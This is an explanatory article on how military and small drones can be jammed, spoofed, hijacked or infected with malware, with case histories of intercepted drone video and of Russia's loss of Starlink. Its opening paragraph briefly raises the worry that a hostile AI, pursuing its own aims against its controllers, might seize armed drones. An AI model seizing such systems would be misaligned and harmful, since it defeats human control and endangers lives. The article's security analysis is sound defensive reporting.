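# Hijacking, spoofing and malware in military drones and other unmanned systems

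## How a military drone is controlled and where an attacker can get in

An unmanned system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard, together with its ground station and the links between them. Armed forces use such systems mostly for reconnaissance and strikes. The crew sends orders to the machine remotely as data, which outsiders have tried to read, block or replace. Insurgents in Iraq watched video from American Predator drones. Iran displayed an American RQ-170 in 2011 and claimed to have brought it down by electronic means. In October 2026 intruders planted a malicious software update at the German drone maker Quantum Systems. These incidents are also relevant to a newer worry, that a hostile AI (an AI system that pursues its own aims against the people meant to control it) might seize armed drones. How much a human or AI intruder can do depends first on which part of the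 system it reaches.

### From the pilot's lever to the engine

The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, is a well-documented example of the large kind. A pilot and a sensor operator, who works the cameras and the targeting laser, control it from a ground control station. The station holds the computers and radios for flying the drone and operating its sensors and weapons. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (2025) prices the Reaper as a set of four aircraft with sensors, a ground control station and a satellite link, any of which an attacker might target.

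When the pilot pulls the throttle lever back, a computer in the station reads the lever's position and turns it into a digital message. A transmitter sends the message over the command link, the connection that carries orders out and status reports back. General Atomics' *Predator B MQ 9 Reaper datasheet* lists two such links, a C-band radio for line of sight and a Ku-band satellite link for anything beyond the horizon. According to *MQ-9 Reaper*, a fact sheet from the Air National Guard's 178th Wing, a crew near the runway handles take-off and landing by direct radio, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite.

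A drone's crew can be on a different continent from the aircraft. In August 2025 a crew at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota was flying a Reaper in the US Central Command area, which includes the Middle East, when its engine failed after a 19-hour mission. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the crew tried to restart the engine, then chose a flat, isolated patch of ground and put the aircraft down there. Signals sent over such distances may also pass through equipment in a third country. Reuters' *Germany's top court dismisses complaint against U.S. drone missions via Ramstein* (2025) describes a relay station at Ramstein Air Base in Germany that sends satellite data to drones.

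Aboard the aircraft, a receiver passes the message to the autopilot, the onboard computer and software that keep the drone flying and carry out its orders. Outsiders cannot inspect the Reaper's autopilot, but they can inspect ArduPilot, a free one that runs on more than a million vehicles. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) traces orders through its code. The autopilot treats an order as a target, such as a position or a speed. It estimates the drone's actual state from accelerometers, a barometer, a compass and satellite navigation, then drives the motors to reduce the difference between that state and the target. A false target or a false measurement can therefore make the aircraft go wrong. Konapalli and colleagues point out that drone controllers typically assume both are trustworthy.

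When the command link fails, the drone switches to lost-link behaviour, a preprogrammed routine. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on an August 2023 accident at Kanoya Air Base in Japan describes control passing from the pilot to this routine and back. A Reaper touched down, and the pilot set the throttle to idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the aircraft lost the signal from the ground, so the routine applied full power and the aircraft took off again, as designed. Six seconds after lift-off, the signal returned and control automatically went back to the pilot. The pilot's throttle was still at idle, so the engine power dropped, and the aircraft stalled and hit the runway, causing a loss of $21.5 million. No attack was involved, and the aircraft followed commands from whichever source its rules put in charge at each moment.

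The drone sends its camera picture back over a video link, which is often separate from the command link. The crew relies on the picture to decide its next order, and many other people may receive it too. Since the early 2000s, American troops on the ground have received pictures directly from aircraft on portable terminals. A wide audience makes the video harder to keep secret, because every legitimate viewer of a scrambled picture needs the means to unscramble it.

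Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* reports that automatic take-off and landing now lets the drone use airfields that have no direct-radio station, and that one operator can control up to three aircraft. This removes some local equipment that an attacker could reach, but makes the drone depend more on the satellite link and onboard software.

### The inputs that do not pass through the pilot's hands

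A drone receives other inputs besides live orders. It uses satellite navigation signals to work out its position. Before take-off, ground staff load a mission plan, which can include the route to follow if the link fails. Technicians connect maintenance computers and carry files to the aircraft on removable drives. Manufacturers send software updates, including new firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. The common names for attacks roughly match these inputs.

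| Attack | Input it uses | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Any radio receiver, for orders, video or navigation | Drowns out the signal so that the receiver cannot use it |
| Spoofing | A receiver or sensor that takes signals from outside, most often satellite navigation | Sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine |
| Hijacking | The path that carries orders | Takes control, so that the drone carries out the attacker's orders |
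| Malware | Files, drives, networks and updates | Runs hostile software on a ground, maintenance or onboard computer |
| Supply-chain attack | A supplier's software, parts or updates | Makes the change before the customer installs the product |

The rows overlap, because a supply-chain attack may deliver malware and the malware may then hijack the drone. The attacks require very different things of the attacker. A jammer needs power and must be within range, and its effect ends when it is switched off. Spoofing needs a more carefully made signal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes false GPS signals that arrive stronger than the true ones. The same survey warns that an attacker who rewrites the firmware can take complete control of the aircraft. An attacker who works through a supplier doesn't need to be near the battlefield,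 and the survey warns that a tampered component may be hard to detect once the drone is on its mission.

### Cheaper drones, and machines on land and water

A small quadcopter system has only a few parts. The pilot holds a controller, often wears goggles that show the live picture, and controls the drone by direct radio over a few kilometres, with no satellite relay or second crew. There may be no military network behind the controller either, which would leave an attacker fewer computers to break into. But the radio, autopilot and firmware often come from the consumer market or public software projects, so anyone can buy or download a copy to study. Some pilots now steer through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, which leaves no command radio to jam.

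A one-way attack drone carries a warhead to a target and explodes there. Many models fly to coordinates that the crew stored before launch and receive no commands in flight, so an attacker has no command link to hijack. These models depend even more on accurate position data, which makes navigation the obvious thing to attack, along with the plan and software they carry at launch.

Ground vehicles work among hills and buildings that block radio, so their operators rely on relays, cables or short distances, and a vehicle that loses its link can just stop. A surface vessel can use satellite communications and satellite navigation because it has open sky above it. A submerged vessel loses both because seawater absorbs nearly all radio signals, so it follows a stored plan and may exchange messages slowly by sound. An attacker's best chance to get in is before it leaves the pier.

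### Secret orders and genuine orders

Encryption and authentication both protect a link, and they are easy to confuse. Encryption scrambles data so that only holders of a secret number, called a key, can read it. Authentication proves that a message came from a holder of the right key and that nobody altered it on the way.

Encryption can hide an order without preventing an attacker from changing it. Suppose a ground station orders a drone to fly heading 090, due east, and the two share a secret key, 472. The station adds the key to the order digit by digit, dropping any tens, and transmits 462. The drone subtracts the key digit by digit and recovers 090. Someone who intercepts 462 learns nothing about the heading, provided that the key is random and never reused. But if an attacker replaces 462 with 562, the drone subtracts the key, gets 190, and turns roughly south. The drone accepts the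 forged order even though the attacker knows neither the original heading nor the new one.

Real ciphers are far stronger than this sum, but one widely used family also combines the message with a stream of key material, and it has the same weakness unless the designers add a check. The station computes a short code from the order and a secret key, and sends it with the order. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the order if the codes differ. This works even if the order is sent unencrypted. Anyone within range can read "heading 090", but nobody without the key can produce the code for "heading 190", so the drone would reject a forged order.

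*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (Shelby, 2026) compared the radio systems that drones use and found gaps in both encryption and authentication. The first version of MAVLink, the message format of the main open-source autopilots, had neither. The second version offers optional signing, which authenticates orders but doesn't encrypt them. Meshtastic, an open-source radio network, encrypts its traffic with a key shared across a whole channel, so a device can prove that it knows the key but not which device it is.

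Authentication alone still leaves the drone open to replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order with its authentication code and transmits both again later. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the content of the order. The usual remedy is to include a running number or the time in the message, as in "order 57, heading 090". The drone rejects a number 57 it has already seen, and if the attacker changes 57 to 58, the code no longer matches the message.

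The link's security then depends on who holds the keys. If every radio in a unit shares one permanent key, as Shelby reports for the built-in encryption of a common hobby telemetry radio, one captured radio can expose all the others. The same questions apply to military link equipment. A key also cannot prove who wrote an order. Malware in the ground control station can insert its own message before the station encrypts and signs it, and the drone will receive a correctly signed order from the real station.

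### How far an intruder got

Reports of "hacked" drones range from someone briefly seeing a drone's video to someone stealing the drone. A five-level scale distinguishes these incidents: seeing, denying, misleading, commanding and firing.

Seeing means reading the drone's video, position or other data. Shelby recounts how researchers found that drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI broadcast their own and their operator's position without encryption, although the company had claimed otherwise. DJI does use strong encryption on the link that carries orders to its drones. Someone who picks up the position broadcast can find the operator, which may be deadly in a war, but gains no influence over the drone's flight.

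Denying means cutting off a link or a signal. It can happen by mistake, as it did at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait in September 2020. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* explains that one crew was landing a Reaper while another unit tried to launch a different one on the same frequency. The landing aircraft rolled into the other station's beam, received two signals at once and could no longer take in data from its own station. It turned left, tried to take off under its lost-link procedure and ran off the runway, at a cost of about $42 million. The other crew had an authentic Reaper station and the right frequency, which is about the best position an intruder could hope for, yet nothing in the summary suggests that the landing aircraft carried out that crew's orders. An attacker who blocks a link triggers whatever behaviour the engineers programmed, which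 may end in a crash but is seldom what the attacker would have chosen.

Misleading means feeding false information to the drone or its crew. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Lithuania's account that Russia used spoofing to steer Ukrainian drones onto allied soil. Lithuania has a stake in the matter, though the method is familiar. A false position diverts a drone that is still flying its own side's mission. It gives the attacker no access to the camera, engine controls or weapons, and a drone with other ways to check its position may detect the mismatch.

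Commanding means that the drone accepts the intruder's orders, which is hijacking in the strict sense. Konapalli and colleagues cite an early experiment by Marty on hobby equipment, an ArduPilot drone whose messages had neither encryption nor authentication. An attacker could take it over in flight by injecting messages. An intruder would need the key, or access to a computer that uses it, to command a drone over a link that authenticates its orders.

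There is no publicly known, confirmed case of an outsider firing a weapon from somebody else's military drone. Controlling the flight path is not enough to do so. On a Reaper, a separate stores management system controls the weapons, and a laser-guided missile such as the Hellfire needs someone to hold a laser on the target. In practice, an attacker would need the video as well as the command link. Rules on who may order a weapon's release add a human barrier.

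An intruder can skip steps on the scale. Malware in a ground control station might let an intruder command the drone without jamming or spoofing anything, and someone who injects orders by radio may never see the picture. The scale also does not measure harm. A one-way attack drone is itself the weapon, so an intruder who commands it can choose where the warhead lands, and one who only misleads it may still send live explosives into a town that nobody had picked as a target.

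## Unencrypted drone video watched by insurgents and intelligence agencies

### Predator video on laptops in Iraq

In December 2008, American forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held recorded video from US Predator drones. In July 2009, they found more recordings on other militants' laptops. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*, some officials concluded that groups trained and funded by Iran were regularly capturing and sharing the video. De Luce (2009), in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*, dates the first laptop to July 2009. Both accounts draw on the Wall Street Journal. IEEE Spectrum's summary of the newspaper's report, *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, also puts the first find in December 2008, so the later date may come from merging the two finds.

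The Journal published the story on 17 December 2009. Its opening, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009), says the militants used SkyGrabber, a program sold online for $25.95. A Russian company had written it to capture music, films and other files that people download by satellite. Andrew Solonikov, one of its developers, said he had no idea it could capture drone video, according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* reports that people in Baghdad used it to watch European football without paying for a subscription.

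A defence official confirmed the story the same day and called it "an old issue that's been addressed". ABC News' *Hacked Drones* reports that military spokesmen declined to say whether every feed was now encrypted. A second official acknowledged at least one interception in Afghanistan. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said a day later that the interceptions had caused no significant damage.

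The Journal's headline said that insurgents had "hacked" the drones. Dale Meyerrose, who had worked on fielding the aircraft as an Air Force officer in the 1990s, rejected the word and compared the insurgents to street criminals listening to police radio. His objection was fair, because the insurgents did not break into a computer, defeat any protection or send anything to the aircraft. Officials found no sign that anyone had jammed a drone or taken control of one, and CBS News' *Mullen* adds that they found no sign of altered video either. The insurgents reached only the first of the five levels of compromise, seeing.

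### A broadcast that anyone in the beam could receive

A Predator far from its base sends its video to a satellite, which relays it to the ground in a beam covering a wide area called the footprint. Anyone in the footprint with a dish and a suitable receiver can pick up the signal without emitting anything the sender could detect. In 1996 Paul Kaminski, then a senior Pentagon official, presented this wide reach as an advantage. In a briefing quoted in CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking*, he explained that the military was borrowing satellite television technology, which gave it a path to "anybody who's in that downward receiving beam".

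Press reports disagreed on whether the insurgents had tapped the satellite signal or the drone's direct radio signal. SkyGrabber is a satellite program, which fits the satellite account. The direct signal would also have been vulnerable to interception. Bellovin (2009), in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos*, calculated that a drone flying at 1,500 metres over flat ground is in line of sight from almost 140 kilometres away, and that a good antenna can make up for a weak transmitter.

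Others had probably found the video earlier. In 2002 a British engineer who scanned satellite signals as a hobby found NATO video from the Kosovo conflict. A 2005 report for the CIA director described a young relative of Saddam Hussein whose job was to intercept American satellite transmissions. One of Saddam's ministers recalled seeing live overhead video before the 2003 invasion, supposedly of US bases in Turkey, Kuwait and Qatar. The report inferred from the minister's account, not from recovered recordings, that the relative had likely downloaded unencrypted drone video.

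### Why the video stayed open

The Pentagon had known about the weakness since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s. *17th December 2009* (Willison, 2009) quotes a passage in which current and former officials told the Journal that fixing it would have delayed the Predator and raised its price. Some also worried about being able to share pictures quickly with allies. Bellovin, writing as an outsider, suspected that video encryption equipment would have added considerable weight and cost in 1995. The military then built many ground stations to the same unencrypted design, and each one made a later change more expensive.

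Distributing the keys was probably harder than encrypting the video. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported before the scandal that the military had more than 3,000 ROVER portable video receivers in the field, and that 15 coalition partners used them as well as the American services. Each receiver would have needed a key. If they all shared one key, a single captured receiver could expose it. A more complicated scheme would give soldiers more chances to make mistakes, and a soldier with the wrong key would see no video.

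In *Intercepting Predator Video*, the security writer Bruce Schneier thought the military had almost certainly been right to leave the video unencrypted. The Predator's command link had always been encrypted because its crews sat at American bases, where keys were easy to manage. Keys were harder to manage for the video, which went to people of many nationalities and security clearances, in places that kept changing. He blamed Cold War habits for leaving only two options, encryption strong enough to defeat the Soviet Union or none, and proposed lighter encryption that soldiers could manage with fewer formalities.

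Readers of his essay argued over whether satellite television had already solved the problem. Nicholas Weaver pointed out that broadcasters give each receiver its own key and cut off any that go missing. Another reader replied that a broadcaster knows its subscribers, but a drone crew in a hastily formed coalition may not know who is watching. That objection has some merit for allies who join at short notice, but it doesn't explain why the Americans' own receivers had no keys for so long.

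Officers working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly discussed the unencrypted video in 2004 and 2005. Two of them described the discussions to the Journal, and Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004* reproduces the opening of the Journal's report. The officers feared that Russia or China would doctor the video, so that a commander would see an empty landscape while enemy tanks drove towards him. They did not have insurgents in mind, whom they considered technically unsophisticated. More senior officers were preoccupied with roadside bombs and largely dismissed the concern.

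Transmitting doctored video would be a more serious attack than anything found in Iraq, because it would mislead the commander. The attacker would have to transmit the false video and get the receiver to accept it. Encryption makes that harder, but authentication is the reliable defence.

### The retrofit

In late 2009 the military had at least 600 drones and thousands of ground stations to upgrade, and it began with those in the most threatened areas. Air Force officials expected the work on the Predator and Reaper to last until at least 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long-time Coming*. In July 2011 the Department of Defense issued a secret instruction, since released, titled *Encryption of Imagery Transmitted by Airborne Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Control Communications*. Under the instruction, pictures that aircraft send by radio "shall be encrypted". It covered crewed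 aircraft too, because their video had the same weakness.

In October 2012, more than a year after that order, over half of the Predators and Reapers were still broadcasting unencrypted video, according to a Wired investigation summarised in *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video*. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012) also put the encrypted share below half and expected encrypting all large drones' video to take another two years. There appears to be no public confirmation that the Air Force finished in 2014, as forecast.

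### What a watcher could learn

Schneier thought the insurgents had gained very little, because someone dipping into random video streams would rarely know what he was looking at. A defence official similarly told ABC News that even trained officers struggled to interpret the pictures. Dakota Wood, an analyst at a Washington think tank, countered that nobody could know which operations had failed as a result of the enemy watching the video.

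The stream may also have given viewers more context than Schneier assumed. In *Reading Mission Control Data out of Predator Drone video feeds*, the pseudonymous researcher Kingcope claimed that it carried mission data alongside the picture, readable whenever the video was unencrypted. A reader of Schneier's essay said the data included latitude, longitude and altitude. If so, a viewer would not have needed to recognise the landscape to work out the location. Nobody has shown that the insurgents in Iraq read or used this data.

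A much better documented case from Lebanon shows how valuable drone video can be to a patient enemy. On the night of 4–5 September 1997, 16 Israeli naval commandos landed on the coast and walked inland towards the village of Ansariya to plant explosives. Bombs went off as they prepared to cross a road. Eleven of the commandos died, along with a doctor from the rescue force.

Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese armed movement, later said it had prepared the ambush after watching Israeli drone video. The Jerusalem Post's *Nasrallah recalls ’97 Shayetet to 'deflect pressure'* notes that the group's deputy leader made the claim in a 2003 book. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, repeated it on television on 9 August 2010 and showed footage. There was reason for scepticism, since he used the same speech to accuse Israel of murdering a former Lebanese prime minister, whose killing an international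 tribunal was then investigating.

The Israeli military had already held three inquiries. The first attributed the attack to a chance encounter. The second found it considerably likely that Hezbollah had planned the attack, but the chief of staff did not accept its conclusions. On the third, two members thought Hezbollah had based the ambush only on estimates, while an air force officer thought the video had probably leaked.

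After Nasrallah's broadcast, a fourth commission compared his footage with Israel's own archive and found a match, according to Ynetnews' *What really went wrong in botched 1997 Shayetet 13 operation?*. One clip, several minutes long, came from a drone flight on 31 August 1997, four days before the landing. The half-hour original repeatedly showed the landing place and the planned route, including the spot where the bombs went off. The commission concluded that someone, most likely Hezbollah itself, had intercepted the video as the drone transmitted it. This finding is much stronger evidence than Nasrallah's word, because the military had maintained for 13 years that the encounter happened by chance and had little to gain from confirming an enemy's boast. When Ynetnews published its account 20 years after the raid, the military acknowledged a "high probability" that the ambush was planned.

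Israeli planners knew the video was unencrypted. In 1997 the military had only two drone systems that could encrypt, and it saved them for operations it considered special. It expected that anyone watching video from the others would see hundreds of flights and be unable to tell which one mattered. According to Yoav Galant, a former commander of the unit, this failed at Ansariya because anyone who watched several flights could work out where soldiers were going to walk. The drones flew along the coast, stopped at a possible landing site, then went back and forth over the path inland and zoomed in on particular points.

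Hezbollah could not tell from the video when the commandos would come. In a 2019 speech recounted in the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *Mustafa Badr al-Din (“Zulfiqar”) and the Ansariya Operation*, Nasrallah said his men planted explosives each evening after the farmers had left the orchards and removed them before morning. The fourth commission also thought the ambush had probably been in place for several nights. On the night of the operation, the commandos changed their route by several hundred metres, but every possible route crossed the same road. Hezbollah had repeated pictures of one place, people who could walk the ground, and days to prepare, none of which Schneier's random viewer in Iraq would have had.

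### Scrambled Israeli video, watched from Cyprus

Israel later encrypted much more of its drone video, but some of the protection was weak. From a mountaintop base on Cyprus, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its American counterpart, the NSA, intercepted video from Israeli drones under a programme called Anarchist. Their analysts had been collecting encrypted video there since 1998. The evidence comes from GCHQ files leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and includes 20 still images from February 2009 to June 2010. The Intercept's *Israeli Drone Feeds Hacked By British and American Intelligence* (2016) published a selection.

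Many of the intercepted pictures looked like television static. The Israelis had scrambled them with a method similar to the one used for subscription television, and the analysts reconstructed them with free software from the internet, without knowing how the scrambling worked. According to a GCHQ training manual, following the video almost live would take considerable computing power, but recovering single frames took little effort. "Hacked" fits this case better than the one in Iraq because the analysts got past the scrambling, although, like the insurgents, they only watched the video.

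Many of the recovered images were grainy and showed only sky or the drone's own landing gear, but they were still useful to an intelligence agency. Some appear to show missiles under the wings of the Heron TP, a large Israeli drone, when Israel would not admit to having armed drones. The arms-trade researcher Pieter Wezeman cautioned that the objects could be other equipment, though a GCHQ analyst wrote in 2012 of regularly collecting signals from Heron TPs "carrying weapons". The agencies hoped for early warning of an Israeli strike on Iran, and a few frames of an armed aircraft might provide it, whereas Hezbollah's planners had needed continuous video of the ground.

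### Analogue video over Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine have made unencrypted video common again. Pilots steer first-person-view (FPV) drones using live video. Many of these drones send it as an analogue signal because the transmitters are cheap and light and add almost no delay. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can watch. Kyiv Post reported that most Russian drones used unencrypted analogue video earlier in the war.

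Ukrainian companies now sell pocket-sized receivers that intercept unencrypted drone video. Chuika 3.0 sounds an alarm when an analogue drone comes within about four kilometres and shows the soldier what the enemy pilot sees. The soldier can then judge whose drone it is and where it is heading, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops deploy Chuika 3.0 detector to intercept FPV drone feeds* (2025). Kvertus added a similar function to its Azimuth detection system, and the video also helps soldiers estimate how soon the drone will arrive, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian Azimuth drone detection system learns to intercept video from Russian UAVs* (2025). These figures and claims come from the developers and their backers. *With This Ukrainian Tech You Can Spy on Russian Drones*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, also credits Chuika with intercepting encrypted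 signals, which appears to conflict with the developers' statement that the video must be analogue.

A soldier who sees his own trench growing larger on the screen knows what the drone is looking at and has perhaps a minute to take cover or shoot, so Schneier's objection that a viewer lacks context hardly applies here. Journalists and electricity repair crews near the front carry the same detectors. Watching the video can also help a unit interfere with the drone. A Ukrainian commander known as Magyar told Kyiv Post that he had given three crews monitoring stations to detect incoming drones and try to disrupt them. By his own count, they succeeded in 61 of 92 cases.

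Russian forces also intercept video from Ukrainian drones, and the recordings can expose technical secrets. One intercepted video showed a Ukrainian attack drone locking on to its target and continuing after losing its signal, which revealed its automatic guidance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*.

Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, explained in *Ukraine war* (2024) that drones steered through a fibre-optic cable emit no radio signal. A video detector therefore cannot pick up their footage. But in autumn 2025 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv told the Institute for the Study of War that Russian forces still relied largely on radio because they lacked trained operators for fibre-optic drones. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Vydun 7.5 Drone Detector Can Hack Russian Drone Feeds* reports that another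 Ukrainian detector, Vydun 7.5, was advertised in March 2026 as able to read analogue video from up to four kilometres away.

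## How military command links are encrypted and authenticated

American crews controlled the Predator over an encrypted link even in the years when anyone under the satellite beam could watch its unencrypted video. To command such an aircraft, an outsider has to get past encryption equipment that governments build and guard to protect their own secrets.

### Certified equipment and the keys inside it

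The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies the encryption equipment that American forces use for classified traffic. One unit sits between the ground control station's computers and its radio, and a matching unit sits aboard the drone. The ground unit encrypts orders before the radio transmits them, so the operators of any satellite or relay along the route cannot read them.

The cipher on a military command link is often public. The US government approved AES, a public standard, for classified information in 2003. According to Shelby, DJI also uses AES on its drones' control links and generates a new key each time the drone is switched on. NSA certification covers the whole device as well as the cipher, so a cheap radio with an excellent cipher can still fail. Examiners check how the device handles keys, whether a faulty part could let unencrypted data through, and whether the device erases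 its keys when someone opens the case.

Governments rarely publish which security checks a particular drone's command link uses, so when a press report calls a link "encrypted", readers cannot tell whether the drone also authenticates each order.

The keys need as much care as the equipment. In American practice, a custodian keeps them under guard. Technicians copy them into a handheld device, the Simple Key Loader, and plug it into the equipment. Each key is valid for a fixed period. Some equipment can also receive a replacement key by radio, encrypted with a separate key used only for this purpose.

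Each extra copy of a key increases the risk that one will be lost, and each of a Reaper's two crews needs a copy in its ground station. If 40 aircraft share one key and one of them comes down in enemy territory, technicians have to load new keys into the other 39 and all their stations. If each aircraft has its own key, the loss compromises only that key, but custodians have to track 40 of them.

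### Common links and common controls

The Pentagon adopted the Common Data Link in 1991 as its standard for sending intelligence from aircraft to the ground. It is a family of compatible radio links that includes smaller versions, such as the Tactical Common Data Link, for smaller drones. The classic version carries 200 kilobits per second up to the aircraft and up to 274 megabits per second down, because commands require much less data than images. Designers can spread the commands across far more radio spectrum than they need, which makes them harder to jam. NATO's counterpart is the standard STANAG 7085. Allies with compatible radios also need suitable encryption equipment and the same keys to exchange data.

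STANAG 4586, another NATO standard, is meant to let one ally's control station work with another ally's drone. The station has a common core that uses standard messages and an aircraft-specific module that translates them into the aircraft's own commands. The standard defines five levels of interoperability. At the first, a user receives the drone's data through someone else, and at the second, directly from the aircraft. At the third, the station controls the cameras and other payload. At the fourth, it also flies the drone, and at the fifth, it can launch and land the drone too.

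These levels describe a station's capabilities, and a commander still has to decide who may use them. STANAG 4586 leaves encryption and sender authentication largely to the data link and national equipment. Its messages can carry a checksum, a number calculated from the contents to detect accidental radio errors. Calculating it requires no secret key, so an attacker who alters a message can calculate a new one. A manufacturer's claim to comply with the standard is good evidence that its drone can work with allied stations, but not that the drone would reject commands from an outsider.

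The radio link adds its own protection. A dish concentrates the signal into a narrow beam, which makes eavesdropping and jamming harder from outside the beam. A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second, in a sequence that both ends derive from a secret key. If it hops among 1,000 channels, an attacker who doesn't know the sequence must either guess the channel or spread the jamming power over all of them, leaving a thousandth on each. Neither method proves who sent a command, and a powerful jammer close to the receiver may overcome both.

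### When a false order arrives

If a link authenticates every order, an attacker without the key has to guess the authentication code, and the drone discards the order if the guess is wrong. A 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 10²⁵ years.

Some slow links use shorter authentication codes to save capacity, which makes the codes easier to guess. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, and an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second could try them all in about 50 days. Designers who shorten the code therefore need to limit failed attempts or change the key often.

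Altering a genuine order works no better than inventing one. The attacker has only destroyed one order, and the station can send it again.

A running number helps a drone detect replayed orders, but messages may arrive out of sequence, so a drone that has accepted order 57 might still need to accept a late order 55. Receivers can allow for this by keeping a short list of recent numbers and accepting each one once. They must also remember the count through a loss of power, or start each flight with a new key, because yesterday's order 57 would otherwise look new after a restart. Orders also need an expiry time, because a running number alone gives no protection if an attacker blocks an order and releases it a minute later, when the drone has still never seen that number.

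### What a sound link leaves open

None of these checks helps against jamming. An attacker who jams the link and has watched the drone's lost-link routine before may know where the aircraft will go. The routine usually relies on satellite navigation, which an attacker can jam or falsify separately.

A backup radio can create a different problem, because an attacker may jam the best-protected link to push the drone onto a weaker one. Shelby includes "adversary-forced" changes among the ways a drone moves from one radio system to another. The backup needs the same protection as the main link, or the drone must refuse important orders sent over it.

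Someone with stolen keys, suitable equipment and a way to reach the receiver can produce orders that pass every check. Keys can be stolen without any code-breaking. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union keys for naval encryption machines for many years, until his arrest in 1985. Short-lived keys limit how long a single theft is useful, but they did little against Walker because he kept supplying new ones.

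Malware inside the ground control station can send orders to the drone without stealing any keys, because the station encrypts and authenticates those orders with its own keys. Engineers can program the drone to reject certain orders, such as one to fly into a forbidden area, but the crew may someday have a legitimate reason to give them.

### Why cheap and exported drones go without

Certified encryption equipment costs money, adds weight and comes with custody rules. Those rules are manageable for a Reaper that returns to a guarded hangar, but make little sense for small attack drones, which units lose every day, because each loss would give the enemy a controlled device. In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. That policy favours commercial radios with good public ciphers and keys that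 soldiers can replace quickly.

When the United States exports military equipment, it decides separately whether the buyer may have its encryption equipment. India bought American military aircraft for years before signing the agreement on secure communications in 2018, and some of those earlier aircraft arrived with commercial equipment in place of the American encrypted sets.

US security requirements for sensitive systems are getting stricter even as small drones become easier to buy. From January 2027, the NSA requires new equipment for national security systems to support ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers, with some exceptions. Shelby also cites a Pentagon mandate that all services adopt "zero trust" by 2027, meaning that a network keeps checking every device and user instead of trusting those already inside. Zero trust is poorly suited to small drones because several of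 their common radio systems cannot prove a device's identity. Shelby also argues that repeating the checks every time a small device switches radios could use a significant part of its communications power.

NATO has an approval process for equipment that protects its classified information, but STANAG 4586, the alliance's standard for drone control, doesn't by itself require members to fit such equipment to every drone. A cheap drone may therefore meet the standard and still rely on a commercial link. Many of the drones in Ukraine rely on such links, and in 2026 both sides were affected by someone else's control of them.

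### How Russia lost Starlink

Russian forces had no permission to use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in Ukraine. They obtained terminals through unofficial imports and activated accounts in the names of people in third countries, according to The Insider's *No connection*. By late 2025 they were mounting terminals on strike drones, and the Russian unit Rubikon was publishing videos of hits 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes Rubikon's pilots using live video to chase moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, the Ukrainian army's main supply route in western Donbas.

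Ukrainian units had an important defence against drones, which was to disrupt their navigation so that they missed their targets. Starlink terminals defeat it by giving the pilot live video to steer by, as The Counteroffensive's *How Elon’s satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster* explains. On 27 January 2026 a drone struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Ukraine treated it as a Starlink-controlled attack, though nobody has independently confirmed that.

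Ukraine and SpaceX responded first with a speed limit, and by 31 January the service was cutting off any terminal that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist, under which SpaceX would serve only terminals the ministry had approved.

Owners had to submit the identifying numbers of each terminal, and *Countering russian drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes how. Military communications officers entered the numbers in DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. Businesses applied through a government website. Civilians took identity papers to a public service centre, and those who owned several terminals had to bring them all. The ministry sent the approvals to SpaceX in batches. According to its *How to complete Starlink verification*, the first batch covered applications made by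 midnight on 3 February. Owners who applied later could still get service back, but had to wait up to 48 hours. Nobody could check whether a terminal was on the list.

Sources differ on when SpaceX switched off unlisted Starlink terminals. *Blocarea Starlink reduce capacitatea de coordonare pe front a trupelor rusești* (Moise, 2026) cites a BBC report that they were switched off from 1 February. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), a bulletin from the Warsaw research centre OSW, gives 5 February. The later date fits better with a first batch that closed on the night of 3 February.

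The whitelist identifies a terminal but not its user. Russians reportedly exploited this by pressing the families of Ukrainian prisoners of war to register terminals in their own names. A terminal obtained that way could still connect a Russian command post, but the speed limit would have cut its connection on a fast drone. The limit did not affect Ukraine's own strike drones because they used Starshield, a military version of the service, which SpaceX provides under US government contracts.

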